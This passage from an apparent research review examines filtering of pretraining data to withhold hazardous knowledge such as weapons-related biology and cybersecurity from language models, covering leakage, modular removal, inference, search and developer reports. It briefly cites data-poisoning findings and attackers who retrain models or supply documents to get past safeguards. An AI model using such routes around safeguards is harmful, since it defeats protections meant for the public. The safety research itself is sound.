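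The 7,000-fold slowdown is also somewhat uncertain, because it probably relies on extending the trend to models smaller than any trained for the comparison. In training of this kind, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/870 of the computation of the largest.

### Small amounts of missed material

Filters miss some of the documents they are meant to remove. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged there were harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn from missed documents. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to withhold Spanish while deliberately letting some Spanish stories through. Even a few missed stories made the models noticeably better at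 predicting Spanish text.

One alternative to filtering reserves a small part of the model's weights for the withheld subject, in this case Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish can change only those weights, and the developer deletes them after training. Spanish text that was not labelled also changes mostly the reserved weights, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from it.

To compare the methods, Shilov and colleagues define leakage as

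leakage = (tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (tokens missed).

By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a model trained on filtered text learns from every missed token in the ordinary way. With reserved weights, the remaining model learned about as much from 144 million missed tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In a later test on Wikipedia, training with reserved weights took 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

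Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If k missed documents are enough to teach a model something and the corpus contains H relevant ones, the filter must miss less than k/H of them. If k is 100, the miss rate must stay below 0.1% for a corpus with 100,000 relevant documents and below 0.01% for one with a million. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* had a miss rate of 1.8%.

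This argument draws on a different problem, because poisoned documents are designed to have an effect, while a missed paper may mention a dangerous fact only once, in passing. Still, a model can learn more from a small amount of text than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from snippets quoted in English pages. In their own experiments, even a slight rise in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Removing far more text than necessary made up for a poor classifier, but the model then learned somewhat less about everything else.

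The published measurements don't yet show filters failing as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method that puts each sensitive subject in its own removable module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, reports tests at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size, and the gap between models with the knowledge and models without it widened with size.

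Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could work better as models grow to some size and worse beyond it, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. The largest filtered models in these studies, at about 7 billion weights, are far too small to test this.

### Did any study measure inference?

The table shows how each group measured what its models had lost.

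| Study | Largest model | Subject withheld | Test | Reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | Multiple choice, probability of answers | No |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Weapons of mass destruction | Multiple choice | No |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss, multiple choice, written answers | No |
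| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Spanish, biology | Loss | No |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, specialised code | Loss | No |

None of these studies measured whether a model could infer withheld facts from the retained text. They measured how well the models recalled or predicted the kind of material the filter had removed. Some questions may have been answerable by inference, but nobody identified which ones or checked whether their premises were still in the training data. None of the studies tested a model that could reason at length. The written answers in Rathi and Radford's study came from small chat models that had not been trained to do so.

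The low scores therefore show that filtering prevents most direct recall. They provide little evidence about whether GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method, would remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge, a question raised on the forum page *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. In the experiments on ordinary models, written reasoning helped models both recall premises and combine them, so tests that don't allow it probably miss much of the inference that a capable model could do.

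One comparison by Shilov and colleagues comes close to testing whether models can infer withheld facts. They trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strictly filtered model predicted biology text less well, so the other model had learned some biology from articles on the related subjects. But an article on a disease often describes the bacterium that causes it, so the comparison can't show how much of that biology the articles stated and how much they only implied.

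### An experiment that would separate inference from leakage

A filtered model can give a right answer because the filter missed a document stating it, or because the model worked it out. To tell these apart, researchers need facts that no missed document could contain. They could write short texts about thousands of invented people like Nora Feld and scatter them through an ordinary pretraining corpus. Each person would be born in the city where some invented observatory stands, and the researchers would randomly assign each observatory to one of eight cities.

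The people would fall into three groups, again at random.

| Group | Text links person to observatory | Text gives observatory's city | Text states birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Broken | Yes | No | Never |
| Leaked | Yes | No | 1, 10 or 100 times |

Nobody could know the birthplaces in the Broken group, so any success there beyond one in eight would come from luck or a flaw in the design. The other two groups then give separate estimates:

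inference = accuracy(Implied) − accuracy(Broken)

leakage = accuracy(Leaked) − accuracy(Broken)

The experiment used 2,000 people in each group, and a separate 2,000 for each number of leaked statements, which was enough to detect differences of about two percentage points.

The researchers would ask for each answer immediately, after filler tokens, and after written reasoning of any length. They would also ask about each premise separately to check that the model had learned it. They would vary how many documents mention each observatory to find out how familiar a bridge entity has to be for the model to combine the premises. Another version could use real observatories, so that only the sentence about the person is new.

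All the groups fit into one corpus, so the experiment needs only one training run. A run for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 GPUs. But a model of that size reasons poorly, and a convincing answer would need a much larger model trained to reason at length. Developers who already train such models could add the invented texts at little extra cost.

Real withheld facts need a different design because filtering will always miss some statements of them. Experts could list the premises from which several hundred such facts could be inferred, and the developer could delete the premises for a random half of the facts. The missed statements would help the model equally with both halves, on average, so any difference in accuracy between the halves would measure inference. However, experts would overlook some premises, as automatic searches for supporting facts also do, which would make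 inference look rarer than it is.

### Models that can search

An agent with web access may not need to infer a withheld fact from its weights, because it can look the fact up. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple form of this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so they could still understand material that filtering had kept them from learning.

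Search also weakens the protection for implied facts. A search engine could block every page that gives Nora Feld's birthplace and still return a page on the Aldous Observatory. A model can combine two premises much more easily when both are in the prompt than when it has to recall them from its weights. A developer would therefore have to withhold the premises from the search results as well as from the training data.

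O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little, since its user could search without it. This is reasonable for a fact that anyone can find and understand. It is less convincing for a capable agent that can read hundreds of papers, identify the relevant ones and plan the next step, because a novice couldn't do this with the same search engine.

More broadly, they reply that filtering should be one of several safeguards. They combined it with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both safeguards mostly failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and give it the relevant documents.

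Rathi and Radford also argue that a model without knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length in writing before it can help, which gives a monitoring system more chances to notice. They found that filtering needn't make other safeguards harder to apply. After training to refuse medical questions, models trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered other questions normally. Models trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

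This reply suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and can monitor its searches and reasoning. The company could also let approved scientists use a database of the withheld material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. With an open-weight model, the user controls the prompt, the tools and any monitoring. Leaving knowledge out of the weights is the safeguard that is hardest for that user to remove, but it doesn't stop the model from using documents the user supplies.

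### What developers say about their own models

Developers have reported some filtering but few details. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

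In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise information about what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers now do some basic filtering for safety. Without more details, outsiders can't tell whether a model's ignorance of a subject comes from filtering or from training to refuse.

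Anthropic, which has published the most research on the subject, called filtering "a blunt instrument" in 2026. A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants to offer virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. With a removable module for each of four sensitive subjects, one training run produces 16 (2⁴) possible versions. Anthropic had not used modules in any Claude model and was not sure it ever would. It also acknowledged that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor modules can separate them.

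In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported filtering the training data for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The model is in the 3-trillion-weight class, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by November 4. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures (InternetUA, 2026, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*). It still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

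This test required the model to apply its knowledge, which none of the research studies required. The drop was small, which could be because a strong programmer can work out much of the withheld material from the code under test, or because the filter missed a great deal. Moonshot's published figures don't separate these two explanations. They also don't show how much of the lost ability came from removing text and how much from removing practice.
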